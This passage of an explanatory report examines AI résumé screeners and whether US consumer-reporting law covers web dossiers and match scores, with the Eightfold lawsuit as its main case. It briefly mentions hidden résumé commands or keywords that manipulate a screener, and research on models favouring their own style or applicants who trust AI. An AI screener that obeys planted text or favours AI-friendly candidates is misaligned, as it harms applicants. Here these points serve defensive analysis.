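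Pagan and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing a screener that reacts little to which model wrote the application, but the right choice depends on what the screener reads. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine screeners when given only letters and the least biased when given letters and CVs, while DeepSeek V3.2 was the most biased when given both. An employer would have to test the exact setup it intends to use, and test again when the vendor changes the model.

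Extracting fixed fields, one of the defences against hidden instructions, should also help here. If the scoring step receives only "12 years of payroll experience", the wording of the original sentence can't affect the score. The employer would lose whatever the prose revealed about the applicant, though that is probably less than it used to be.

### When the screener also reads profiles and posts

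An applicant's writing style could matter less when a screener reads web material. Many pipelines first turn profiles, portfolios and posts into a dossier, so the model may rewrite both clumsy and polished profiles in its own style before they are scored. An applicant who had AI write her LinkedIn page would then lose much of her advantage, unless the page also contained more relevant facts.

The dossier could create a different problem. If the same model writes the dossier and scores the applicant, it reads a dossier in its own style alongside a résumé in the applicant's. Anna Martin's dossier might repeat the false theft accusation in fluent prose, while the record in her favor is in a résumé she wrote herself. If the model treats familiar text as more reliable, it might give the dossier too much weight. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the experiments on résumés measured which text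 a model rates more highly, not which it treats as more reliable. In the misinformation experiment described earlier, the style of a false passage made little difference to how much it misled the model.

Posts also reveal opinions, including opinions about AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a way to test whether these affect screening. The test uses 566 résumés from the same LiveCareer collection and changes only the self-introduction, so that the candidate expresses either trust in AI or scepticism about it. The sceptical version stays professional and talks about verification, accountability and human oversight. A model then compares versions of the same candidate. Few people discuss their trust in AI on a résumé, but many do on social media, so any such bias would matter more for a screener that reads posts. Neither of Xu and colleagues' remedies addresses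 bias based on an applicant's opinions.

Shambaugh worried that a model would side with an AI author in a dispute, and a preference for a style does not show that it would. Xu and colleagues' screeners chose between two flattering descriptions of one person, with nothing to dispute and no label identifying the writer. Research on labels is somewhat more relevant. Pagan and colleagues cite a study in which a model's name on a text shifted preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote it. Claude favored text labelled as its own, but Gemini favored text falsely labelled as Claude's, so the effect wasn't simply a preference for a model's own name. A direct test would give a screener the agent's attack and Shambaugh's rebuttal, swap only the labels identifying which author was the AI, and check whether the screener's summary of Shambaugh changed.

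## Consumer-reporting law and three earlier disputes over web profiles

American law sometimes lets an applicant see a false accusation in her dossier while she can still answer it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 is best known for regulating credit bureaus, but it also covers reports that employers buy about applicants. Whether it covers a web dossier depends mainly on who compiled the dossier and why.

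### What makes a dossier a consumer report

Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "consumer report". The statute, reproduced in the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), defines this in several parts. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce the Act.)

The report must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, to supply consumer reports to third parties. The information must bear on at least one listed subject, such as the person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Finally, the information must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for a job, credit, insurance or a few other things.

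The definition of a consumer report is partly circular, since the report must come from an agency, and an agency is a business that sets out to supply such reports. The outcome of a dispute often depends on the business's purpose. The information doesn't have to be private or financial, so a summary of public web pages can qualify.

The Act's definition of a consumer report excludes reports that cover only the reporting party's own dealings with the person. If a former employer describes Anna Martin's work to a new one, that isn't a consumer report. A company that collects the former employer's opinion and sells it can't use this exclusion, because it is passing on somebody else's experience.

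### What the vendor and the employer owe the applicant

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | Employer | Tell the applicant about the report in a document that contains nothing else, and get written permission |
| Certification | Employer | Assure the agency that it has done so, will provide a copy before any adverse action and won't use the report to break discrimination law |
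| Copy before adverse action | Employer | Give the applicant the report and a description of her rights before rejecting her even partly because of it |
| Accuracy | Agency | Follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" |
| Access | Agency | On request, show her the file, its sources and who obtained a report for employment purposes in the past two years |
| Dispute and correction | Agency | Investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or impossible to verify |
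| Age limits | Agency | Leave out most adverse items more than seven years old, except convictions |

An adverse action is a refusal to hire or any other employment decision that harms the applicant. The wording is broad enough that a low ranking might count if it means nobody reads the application.

The copy is probably the most valuable of these rights, because she gets it even if she suspects nothing. But the Act doesn't say how long the employer must wait after sending it, or require the employer to keep the job open during a dispute. She could get the error corrected after 30 days and find that somebody else started work in the second week. For trucking and some other transport jobs, an employer that has dealt with the applicant only remotely can reject her first and notify her within three business days.

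The right of access also has gaps. An agency doesn't have to disclose "risk scores or predictors", and a suitability score might count as one. A file consists only of what the agency has "recorded and retained", so a vendor that runs a new search for each order and deletes the results may have little to show an applicant. But an unemployed person who plans to apply for work within 60 days can request her file free once a year. If Anna Martin knew which vendors to ask, she could look for the theft accusation before any employer did.

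The age limits don't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, and many accountants earn more than that. They wouldn't help Anna Martin at any salary, because the page about her is only two years old.

### Damages and California's stricter law

For a willful violation, which courts take to include a reckless one, the applicant can recover either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss. The court can add punitive damages, and the defendant pays her legal fees if she wins. For a negligent violation, she can recover only her actual losses and legal fees. She has to sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of when it happened, which suits secret reports better than the usual defamation deadlines.

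Few lawyers would be interested in one applicant's $1,000 claim, but a class of 1,000 applicants who received the same defective form could claim between $100,000 and $1 million. This helps explain why much of the litigation is about paperwork.

The Act also generally bars an applicant from suing the agency or the employer for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over a report if she learned what it says through the Act's disclosures. The exception is false information furnished with malice or intent to injure her. A vendor that carelessly repeated the accusation might be able to claim this protection, but the person who planted it would have trouble doing so.

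California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) is stricter than the FCRA. The FCRA defines an "investigative" report as one that draws on personal interviews, whereas California's definition covers information about character gathered by almost any means. *No Actual Harm Required* (Maatman, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a January ruling, *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific*, that lets people claim the California statute's $10,000 minimum without showing actual injury. That is ten times the FCRA's maximum for a person who can't prove a loss. The minimum doesn't apply in class actions, but it could determine whether a single applicant can find a lawyer.

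### Social Intelligence and the public web

Social Intelligence, a company in Santa Barbara, began selling employers reports on applicants' social media in September 2010. It looked for material such as racist remarks, explicit photographs and illegal activity. Its chief executive, Max Drucker, told Dice's *Employers Look More Closely at Social Media Activity* (2011), "All we assemble is what is publicly available on the Internet today." He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but assembling information is one of the two activities named in the legal definition of a consumer reporting agency.

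The FTC's staff investigated Social Intelligence and wrote to its lawyer on May 9, 2011. Mithal (2011), an associate director who signed the letter, stated that the company was a consumer reporting agency because it assembled or evaluated information that others used to decide who was eligible for a job. Mithal added that an agency must take reasonable steps to ensure the accuracy of what it reports from social networks, just as it must with other sources.

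The company hadn't contested the point. According to MediaPost's *FTC: Data Mining Company Subject To Consumer Protection Laws*, it already considered itself a consumer reporting agency and required employers to get applicants' permission. A staff letter also doesn't bind a court, so the letter is useful evidence of how the regulator read the law but a weak precedent.

The FTC staff took no further action "at this time", and their letter warns against reading that as a finding that no violation had occurred. Dice wrongly reported that the FTC had found the company in compliance.

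### Spokeo and the disclaimer

Spokeo compiled profiles of millions of people from social networks, data brokers and other sources. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed on the FTC's behalf, alleged that these profiles were consumer reports. The profiles could include a person's address, marital status, ethnicity, religion and hobbies, so it was hard to dispute that they described personal characteristics.

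The case depended on the purpose for which Spokeo sold its profiles. It had many kinds of customers, but it had bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms related to applicant screening. Its home page had a tab for recruiters, whom it urged to "Explore Beyond the Resume". In 2010 it changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that nobody could use its information for purposes the FCRA covers. The complaint treated this as inadequate because Spokeo hadn't cut off existing customers or otherwise made sure they obeyed the new terms. JD Supra's *Online Data Seller Settles with FTC over Sale of Social Media Data* notes that the FTC had also rejected such disclaimers in warning letters to the makers of background-check apps.

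Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle what the FTC called its first case about selling internet and social media data for employment screening. The maximum penalty was then $3,500 for each knowing violation, so the settlement would cover fewer than 230 violations at that rate, which is few for a company with millions of profiles. Spokeo admitted nothing and no judge ruled on the disclaimer, so a company with a similar disclaimer could still argue that the government was wrong.

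### LinkedIn and the list of possible references

LinkedIn won a similar dispute in 2015. Its Reference Search feature showed paying users a member's employers, along with people in their own network who might have worked there at the same time as the member. Tracee Sweet was told she would get a hospitality job, but the company changed its mind after checking some references. She and three other job seekers sued LinkedIn under the FCRA. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected their claims on four separate grounds in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*.

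The judge first held that the employment histories fell under the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a person, because members had given them to LinkedIn. This is the least convincing of the judge's grounds, because an employment history mostly records dealings with employers, and the FTC's staff had refused to apply the exclusion when a bank passed on details from customers' loan applications. The judge distinguished the bank example because the bank's customers, unlike LinkedIn's members, hadn't supplied their details for sharing.

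For the same reason, the judge held that LinkedIn wasn't acting as a consumer reporting agency when it published the histories. It was doing what its members had asked. The judge contrasted this with an earlier lawsuit against Spokeo, where nothing indicated that the plaintiff had volunteered the information.

The two remaining grounds concerned the list of possible references. The judge found that the list described other people rather than Sweet, since it didn't show that she knew them. He also found that it wasn't meant for deciding whether to hire her. An employer used it to find people who might have an opinion of her, much as it could use the telephone directory of her current workplace. Both grounds seem sound, because the list didn't include anything said in the conversation that lost Sweet the job, though it may have led to that conversation.

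A dossier from a social media screening service differs on every point. The applicant didn't supply the pages, the vendor describes them as about her, and the employer uses them to judge her. Even the bookkeeper's rude posts would probably count, because the vendor would be presenting them as Anna Martin's. The ruling is more helpful to companies whose tools only point a recruiter somewhere else. It also addressed only the complaint as written, and the judge gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend it, according to Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report*.

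### How much injury a plaintiff needs

An applicant can sue over a violation in federal court only if they have standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to web profiles in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). Thomas Robins, who was out of work, said Spokeo's profile wrongly described him as employed, wealthy and married, with a graduate degree. The errors were flattering, but he argued they could make him look overqualified. The Court held that the harm must be concrete, though it needn't be tangible, and that breaking the statute isn't an injury in itself. It sent the case back, and an appeals court later decided that Robins had described enough harm to continue.

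*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to the problem of identity matching. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. It placed alerts in the files of 8,185 class members. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose alerts had gone to businesses could seek damages for the inaccuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because they had not shown that anyone outside TransUnion received their alerts. The Court compared their files to a defamatory letter left in its author's desk drawer.

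Anna Martin would probably have standing to sue as soon as a vendor sent an employer the accusation of theft. If the vendor only stored it, she probably couldn't get damages in federal court, even though the vendor might send it out the next time an employer ordered a report on her. Applicants who complain only about a defective consent form often fail too.

The Act also allows suits in state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule. California's appeal courts disagree about what to require instead. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), one held that an applicant couldn't sue under the FCRA over a defective disclosure form that hadn't harmed him. Troutman Pepper (2023) points out that Limon had known he could withhold his consent to the check. On June 4, 2026, another held in *Askins v. CRST Expedited* that an applicant didn't need a concrete injury to sue, as Fliegel and Simons explain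 in *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*. Terry Askins had applied online to a trucking company. He argued that its forms were long and confusing and that he hadn't realised it would run a background check, according to HRD's *California ruling expands FCRA background check class action risk*. Until California's supreme court settles the matter, trial judges there can generally choose which ruling to follow.

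The split doesn't extend to ICRAA in the same way. *Yeh* and *Parsonage v. Walmart*, also from 2026, both allowed claims without further injury. *Yeh* was about checks on tenants, according to Consumer Watchdog. Mondaq reports that the courts distinguished *Limon* because California's legislature had wanted a stricter law than the FCRA, partly so that plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove actual damages.

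A rule like the one in *Askins* could solve a practical problem for applicants screened by software, though employers understandably dislike paying people whom a bad form didn't harm. A rejected applicant seldom knows what was in a dossier about her, but she can know that nobody asked her permission to compile one. If the lack of permission is enough to start a lawsuit, she can then ask the court to make the employer and vendor hand over the dossier.

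### When Anna Martin's employer buys a report

Arrangement A, in which a vendor sells the employer a dossier, fits the Act well. The vendor regularly assembles information for a fee, an accusation of theft bears on character, and the employer buys the report to help decide whom to hire. The search software may now use a language model, but the legal relationship is the same one the FTC's staff examined in 2011.

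Anna Martin should therefore receive a separate form before the search and a copy of the report before any rejection that relies on it. The copy would show her the complaints page and the bookkeeper's posts. She could tell the employer at once that the posts aren't hers, and dispute both items with the vendor.

The weak point is that the employer judges whether the report influenced its decision. A recruiter who reads about the theft and then prefers another candidate may sincerely believe the choice was based only on experience. Anna Martin may then never get her copy of the report. She would remember signing the form, so she could still request her file from the vendor, but most people who get a polite rejection probably wouldn't think to do that.

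### What maximum possible accuracy would demand

The Act requires vendors to follow reasonable procedures but doesn't make them liable for every error. Whether a procedure is reasonable depends on how likely and harmful a mistake is and how much it would cost to prevent.

The vendor would have difficulty defending its use of name, trade and city to match the posts to the bookkeeper. *TransUnion* didn't set a standard for matching, but the jury in that case had found the bureau's name-only procedure unreasonable. Choosing to report accounts at 70% confidence is hard to reconcile with "maximum possible accuracy" if a simple check would reduce the uncertainty. The employer could make that check when it contacts the applicant for permission, which it already has to do. The permission form could not contain other questions, but a second form could ask which accounts are hers.

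The complaints page is harder because it really is about her. If the vendor's report presents the allegation as fact, the report is wrong. If it instead quotes the post correctly and labels it as anonymous, the vendor could argue that the report is accurate because the post does contain that allegation. Courts have often held that a technically true report can still violate the Act if it is seriously misleading, but they might disagree on whether a clearly labelled allegation is seriously misleading.

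The Act has a corroboration rule for personal interviews. If an agency interviews a neighbour or acquaintance who says something damaging, it must try to confirm this with another source that has independent and direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. A vendor that telephoned the person who wrote the complaint would have to look for confirmation, but one that copied the complaint from a website apparently would not. An applicant could reasonably argue that the general accuracy duty should require similar care with an anonymous page, which is even less reliable than a named neighbour.

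Her position improves once she disputes the accusation, because the vendor must delete an item it can't verify. It could hardly verify a theft that an unknown person described without evidence. The vendor might reply that it has verified that the page exists, but if that were enough, the right to dispute web material would protect applicants very little.

Deleting the accusation from the vendor's file doesn't remove the page from the web, and the next search could find it again. The Act requires procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing, so a vendor would need to keep a record of what it had removed and block it from later reports. She can also ask the vendor to notify any employer she names that received the accusation in the previous two years. Other vendors could still find the page, and she would have to repeat the process with each one.

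### When the recruiter asks a chatbot

In arrangement C, the recruiter types Anna Martin's name into a general chatbot. An employer that looks up an applicant for its own use generally falls outside the Act, because it isn't supplying reports to third parties. Without a consumer reporting agency there is no consumer report, so the duties to disclose, get consent and provide a copy don't arise. The same has always been true of a recruiter using a search engine. Arrangement B, in which the employer runs licensed software, is less clear. The Eightfold lawsuit and since-withdrawn federal guidance both bear on it.

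When a lender refuses a consumer loan because of information from someone other than a consumer reporting agency, the Act requires the lender to disclose the nature of that information if asked. Congress included no equivalent rule for employment. California goes slightly further than federal law. An employer there that collects certain public records itself, such as convictions and court judgments, must generally give the applicant a copy. That rule doesn't cover an anonymous complaint, which isn't a public record of that kind.

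The gap gives employers an incentive to search for applicants themselves. Justia's Verdict (2012) observed that many companies were hiring outside firms to collect social media data and strip out details such as race, to avoid discrimination claims. An employer that hires such a firm takes on the FCRA's duties, which it can avoid by letting a recruiter type names into a chatbot. But the chatbot search is less careful, and the employer sees everything the outside firm would have removed.

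The applicant's best argument would be that the chatbot's provider is itself a consumer reporting agency. The provider assembles information about her and delivers it to a third party, often for a subscription fee. The recruiter uses the chatbot's answer to assess her, and it may well describe her character. Unlike LinkedIn's list of references, the answer can contain the accusation itself. A free chatbot would be harder to fit into the definition, which normally requires a fee.

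Purpose is the main obstacle to applying the Act even to a paid chatbot. A general chatbot answers questions about recipes, software and tax, and the fact that some customers use it to screen applicants doesn't mean its provider assembles information in order to supply employment reports. Some courts have read the definition of a consumer report to include information that could be used for employment, but the court in the LinkedIn order noted criticism that this reading would bring almost any gathering of information about people under the Act. A court would probably side with the provider of a general chatbot if the provider did nothing to attract recruiters.

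The answer could change if the provider advertised candidate research or sold a version for recruiters. It would look much more like Spokeo, and a line in its terms of service forbidding employment use might not protect it. The provider would have to identify its recruiting customers, obtain their certifications before supplying reports and handle disputes from people who had never used its product. It could do this for a recruiting service with a few thousand business customers, but doing it for every question about a named person would be close to impossible. That is another reason to expect courts to resist treating all chatbots as consumer reporting agencies.

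## Kistler v. Eightfold: is an AI match score a consumer report?

Arrangement B, in which an employer runs licensed software on its own applicants, falls between buying a background report and typing a name into a chatbot. Two job applicants are suing Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company in Santa Clara, California, over such software. They argue that the score it gives each applicant is a consumer report, so they had a right under the FCRA to see it and correct any errors behind it. Fisher Phillips thought this could be the first lawsuit to apply the FCRA to an AI hiring tool.

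The plaintiffs' lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, set out the facts in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, dated January 20, 2026. Erin Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied to PayPal for two senior product jobs in December 2025, using forms whose web addresses contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job on responsible AI and got an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold. They don't say what scores they received, presumably because they have never seen them, or point to a specific error in their data.

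The plaintiffs' complaint is about secrecy, as the National Law Review notes. They don't allege bias, although one of their lawyers, Jenny Yang, used to chair the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The plaintiffs say Eightfold supplied reports without getting the certifications that the Act requires from employers.

### How Eightfold calculates the score

The best description of the scoring is *AI-powered talent matching*, a post by an Eightfold AI engineer, and the complaint follows it closely. The software works in three steps.

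Eightfold's software first converts each résumé and job description into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Language models produce the lists, and Eightfold's own models then shorten them. This lets the software identify people who may do similar work under different titles, such as a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer.

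Next, the software calculates features that a person could interpret, such as how well the applicant's skills fit the job. It represents each skill, job title and employer as a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. One feature covers every skill on the résumé, and another covers only skills from recent jobs. The software also predicts the applicant's next job title and employer from the order of her past ones, and checks how well the predictions fit the vacancy. Recruiters can also name successful employees, and the software compares the applicant with them.

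Finally, another model combines hundreds of features into a prediction. Eightfold trained this model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, using records of who advanced, who was hired and who did well. The software scales the prediction to a number from 0 to 5, rounded to the nearest half point, which Eightfold calls the Match Score. Recruiters see it as a row of stars.

Rounding leaves only 11 possible scores, so in a pool of 300 applicants at least 28 must have the same score. It can also magnify a trivial difference, since a raw 3.74 appears as 3.5 and a raw 3.76 as 4. The prediction is partly about recruiters' behavior. According to the engineer, the formula favors people likely to "succeed at securing the job", which isn't the same as doing it well.

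The plaintiffs describe the system as a proprietary large language model that draws on more than 1.5 billion data points. In the engineer's account, language models have a smaller role. They turn text into numbers, and a different model does the scoring. This makes little difference under the FCRA, which doesn't depend on the type of software. It could matter for prompt injection, because the engineer doesn't describe any model that reads the résumé and writes a verdict, which a hidden command could dictate. Hidden keywords might still raise the values of the skills features.

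### Does Eightfold look beyond the résumé?

The two sides disagree most about whether Eightfold adds outside information to what an applicant submits.

| Data | What the plaintiffs allege | What Eightfold's documents say | What Eightfold has said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé and application | Eightfold scores them | The same | The same |
| The applicant's professional profiles elsewhere | Eightfold collects them and adds them to her profile | It may collect them, in one passage only if the employer asks | It uses what applicants submit and what customers authorise |
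| Social media, location and device activity | Eightfold collects them and uses them in the evaluation | It may use professional social networks, and receives cookie and device data from users of its platform | It does not scrape social media |
| Other people's careers | Eightfold trains its model on them | It trains on hundreds of millions of careers and anonymises personal data first | It has not disputed this publicly |

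For the professional profiles, the plaintiffs rely on Eightfold AI's *Privacy policy* (2024), which they say confirms that the platform takes data from LinkedIn and two sites that programmers use, Stack Overflow and GitHub. The policy names all three, but says Eightfold collects data from them "if it is so instructed by our Customers". It also says this helps customers locate suitable people, which sounds more like sourcing than screening people who have already applied.

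Other parts of the policy are more helpful to the plaintiffs. One says that Eightfold may obtain information from commercial data suppliers and public sources such as professional social networks, without mentioning any instruction from a customer. Another, under a heading about data that Eightfold itself controls, says it may use public sources to keep candidates' profiles up to date. The complaint doesn't quote that second sentence, although it is probably the policy's best evidence that Eightfold acts on its own account. But both passages describe only what Eightfold may do, which doesn't prove that it did so when Kistler applied.

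The plaintiffs also cite an Eightfold brochure, which lists LinkedIn, Crunchbase and GitHub among the public sources the platform analyses, and a patent document with a diagram that includes public data. Both are suggestive, but the brochure could describe how the model learned about careers in general, and companies often patent designs they don't use.

Eightfold disputes the claims, as Kulp reported in January. In a statement to HR Brew (2026), it said it uses information that applicants "choose to submit" and "data authorized by our customers under contract". The second phrase is broad enough to cover a LinkedIn profile that an employer had asked Eightfold to fetch. A company that buys profiles from a supplier can also truthfully say that it doesn't scrape them, so the denial and the policy could both be accurate. AI CERTs' *Eightfold Lawsuit Tests AI Hiring Rules*, an article that may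 be partly machine-written, says a spokesman told Reuters that the platform uses only data provided by clients or candidates. That stricter claim would be harder to reconcile with the policy.

The allegation about social media, location and device tracking is weaker. The complaint alleges this about both women "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client suspects something but has no direct proof. The policy's passage about cookies and device data doesn't mention scoring. The plaintiffs also quote the policy as saying Eightfold draws inferences about people's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence". This wording closely follows a category in California's privacy law, which companies have to refer to when they list the data they collect, so Eightfold may have copied it to be safe and not because it profiles people psychologically.

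Even if Eightfold collects everything the policy describes, it draws on a much narrower range of web sources than Fama or Ferretly. The sources in the policy hold professional information, and nothing suggests that Eightfold searches anonymous complaint sites.

The two sides also disagree about corrections. Eightfold told HR Brew that candidates can view their information and correct errors, though under its policy it generally refers them to the employer to do so. The plaintiffs say they had no chance to see the outside data or the result. An applicant who can edit her résumé on a careers page still can't tell whether the software has attached someone else's job to it.

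### The plaintiffs' case

The plaintiffs can easily show purpose, the main obstacle to treating a general chatbot as a consumer reporting agency, because Eightfold sells its product to employers for hiring. They still have to show that Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about applicants, and that what it sends employers bears on personal characteristics or another subject listed in the Act.

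The plaintiffs could lose the argument about LinkedIn and still win the case, because the Act covers "assembling or evaluating" information. A company that grades a résumé with its own model is evaluating information, even if it adds no other data. Outside data would make the claim much stronger, because the applicant didn't supply it and can't check it.

The score's form probably won't stop it from being a consumer report. *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, notes that an algorithm can produce a consumer report just as a person can, and that courts have sometimes treated evaluations and predictions about a person as covered. The firm expects the result to depend on whether employers use the score to decide who is eligible, and whether a third party really supplies it.

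The plaintiffs also appeal to history. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill in 1969, he described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded drinking and adultery, based mostly on what neighbours said. In 1970 a member of Congress warned that computers could reduce a person's life and character to "impersonal 'blips'". The warning answers the objection that Congress couldn't have had computers in mind, but neither statement shows that Congress was thinking of job matching. A neighbour's story about adultery is also plainly about character in a way that a skills comparison isn't.

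Eightfold could use that difference in its defense. One of its documents says the Match Score is "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" and measures only her fit with a particular job. But "personal characteristics" is a very broad phrase, and a prediction of someone's next career move seems to fall within it. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the platform also labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert". Such labels would clearly describe personal characteristics, but the engineer's post doesn't mention them.

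### Eightfold's case

Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that employers build its software into their own HR systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide. On this view, the employer is using a tool to evaluate its own applicants, much as it might use a spreadsheet, and no report goes to a third party because the score never leaves the employer's system.

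Eightfold's best precedent is probably *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial judges in California. The association, known as Fannie Mae, buys mortgages from lenders and gives them software for assessing borrowers. The software wrongly treated a couple's earlier sale of a house as a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because the lenders who used the software assembled and evaluated the information, even though the software applied Fannie Mae's own rules.

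The plaintiffs can distinguish *Zabriskie* in two ways. The credit information in that case came from bureaus already subject to the Act, whereas the plaintiffs say Eightfold gathers outside data itself. The court also relied on Fannie Mae's purpose, which was to tell lenders which loans it would buy. Eightfold doesn't hire the applicants it scores, and the score is a large part of what it sells. Still, if Eightfold only scores what applicants and employers give it, *Zabriskie* looks difficult to overcome. The decision doesn't settle the claim under ICRAA, California's stricter statute, whose definition of an agency also covers collecting, compiling and transmitting information.

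Polenberg (2026), a Florida business lawyer, makes the argument for software providers more fully in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled the system. Polenberg stresses that software produces a score only when someone activates it, so the developer never decides to assess a particular person. But the Act clearly covers background-check companies, which also wait for an employer to order a report. Polenberg's comparison with database software is imperfect too, because a database returns what customers stored, while a Match Score also depends on what Eightfold learned from other people's careers.

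The question about control is more useful to Eightfold. The employer defines the job, can choose which employees to compare applicants with, and decides how to use the stars, if at all.

The National Law Review suggests that Eightfold might also use the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a person, which helped LinkedIn in 2015. Applicants upload résumés through Eightfold's pages and want employers to see them. But a profile from an outside source goes beyond those dealings, and a prediction based on strangers' careers probably does too.

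A judge may also worry about how far the plaintiffs' reading would reach. If grading a résumé were enough to create a consumer report, nearly every company that sells a ranking tool would need accuracy procedures, employer certifications and a department for disputes. ZwillGen thinks no state law on AI in hiring imposes anything close to that burden. Polenberg would leave any new rules to legislatures. The plaintiffs can reply that the Act exempts certain interview-based reports by employment agencies if the applicant consents. Congress would hardly have needed that exemption if assessing applicants for employers were always outside the Act.

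### No ruling yet on the motion

The plaintiffs sued in a California state court, and Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California on March 2. AI CERTs gives June 18 as the date for the plaintiffs' written opposition to the motion. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of the theory and mentioned no decision. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

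At this stage, the judge generally has to accept the plausible facts that the plaintiffs allege, so Eightfold can't win the motion just by denying that it collects outside data. It has to show either that it would only be a software provider even if it did collect that data, or that the allegation has too little detail to be plausible. If the motion fails, the plaintiffs can demand records of which sources the platform consulted about them, which would be far better evidence than a privacy policy.

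Eightfold could also argue that a missing form didn't injure anyone. But a federal court that agreed would normally send the case back to California's state courts, where it is unsettled whether plaintiffs need an injury to sue.

### The guidance that the government withdrew

For a few months, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the FCRA with the FTC, took a position close to the plaintiffs'. Its Circular 2024-06, published in October 2024, addressed background dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment decisions.

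The complaint quotes two passages on when a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information. The first covers a company that collects data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The second covers a company whose scores use data from sources other than the employer receiving them, including the company's other customers or public sources.

The passage on training could cover even a product that looks only at the résumé, but it is the more doubtful of the two. The careers of a million strangers affect Anna Martin's score, but they aren't information about her, and Eightfold says it anonymises personal data before training. The passage on outside sources is easier to defend, because it describes a company that gets information about an applicant from elsewhere and passes on the result. It also wouldn't cover a vendor that uses only what the applicant and employer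 provide.

The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw, which calls applicants' protection a "legal grey area". The plaintiffs cite the circular without mentioning that it was rescinded.

Rescinding the circular did not change the statute, so the plaintiffs can still make the same arguments. The circular never bound the courts. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so they would have followed the circular's reasoning only as far as they found it persuasive. But the withdrawal makes it unlikely that the current CFPB would bring such a case itself.

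The circular's withdrawal may also affect how much money is at stake. The plaintiffs can recover damages without proving a loss only if the violation was willful, and they cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew its duties. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't act recklessly if it follows a reasonable reading of the Act, even a mistaken one. The only applications with dates in the complaint were made in July or December 2025, after the withdrawal, so Eightfold can argue that the government was no longer warning it. The plaintiffs can answer that Eightfold had already been warned. They had also been applying to its customers since 2022 and 2023, so some of their applications may fall within the months when the circular was in force.

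### Anna Martin under arrangement B

If Anna Martin applies to an employer that licenses a scoring product, whether the FCRA protects her would depend mainly on how the product works, which she has no way of knowing at the time.

| Design | Who gathers the data | Pooled across employers? | Who produces the score | Her claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: scores her résumé using the employer's criteria and past hires | She and the employer | No | The vendor's model, in the employer's account | Weak |
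| Searching: also looks her up online when she applies | The vendor's engine, on the employer's setting | No | The vendor's model, in the employer's account | Uncertain, but reasonable |
| Pooled: keeps one profile of her for use with many employers | The vendor | Yes | The vendor's model, from the vendor's records | Strong |

With the closed design, she would have to argue that evaluating her résumé is enough. In California, she would probably lose under *Zabriskie*. A judge in Denver, where she lives, could disagree, because Denver is under a different appeals court. But the software-provider argument is strongest when the vendor adds no information of its own.

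The searching design resembles Manatal's. The vendor would argue that the employer ordered the search by leaving the feature on. Her lawyer would reply that the employer chose none of the pages. The vendor's engine selected the platforms to browse and the accounts to treat as hers, and the vendor had switched the feature on by default. Her lawyer seems to have the better argument, since an employer that orders a report from Fama also starts the process and sets the policy. If the software found and summarised the complaints page, she could also easily show that the result concerned her character, because it would contain an accusation of theft against her.

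A vendor with the pooled design works much like a traditional credit bureau. If it merged the bookkeeper's LinkedIn profile into Anna Martin's, the mistake could follow her from one employer to the next. The plaintiffs allege something similar, that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data and can use it when she applies elsewhere. According to Eightfold's policy, customers' contracts determine how long it keeps the data it handles for them. By contrast, Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that a court treated applicant data on Workday's hiring platform as the employers' own, held in separate accounts that the vendor isn't free to open.

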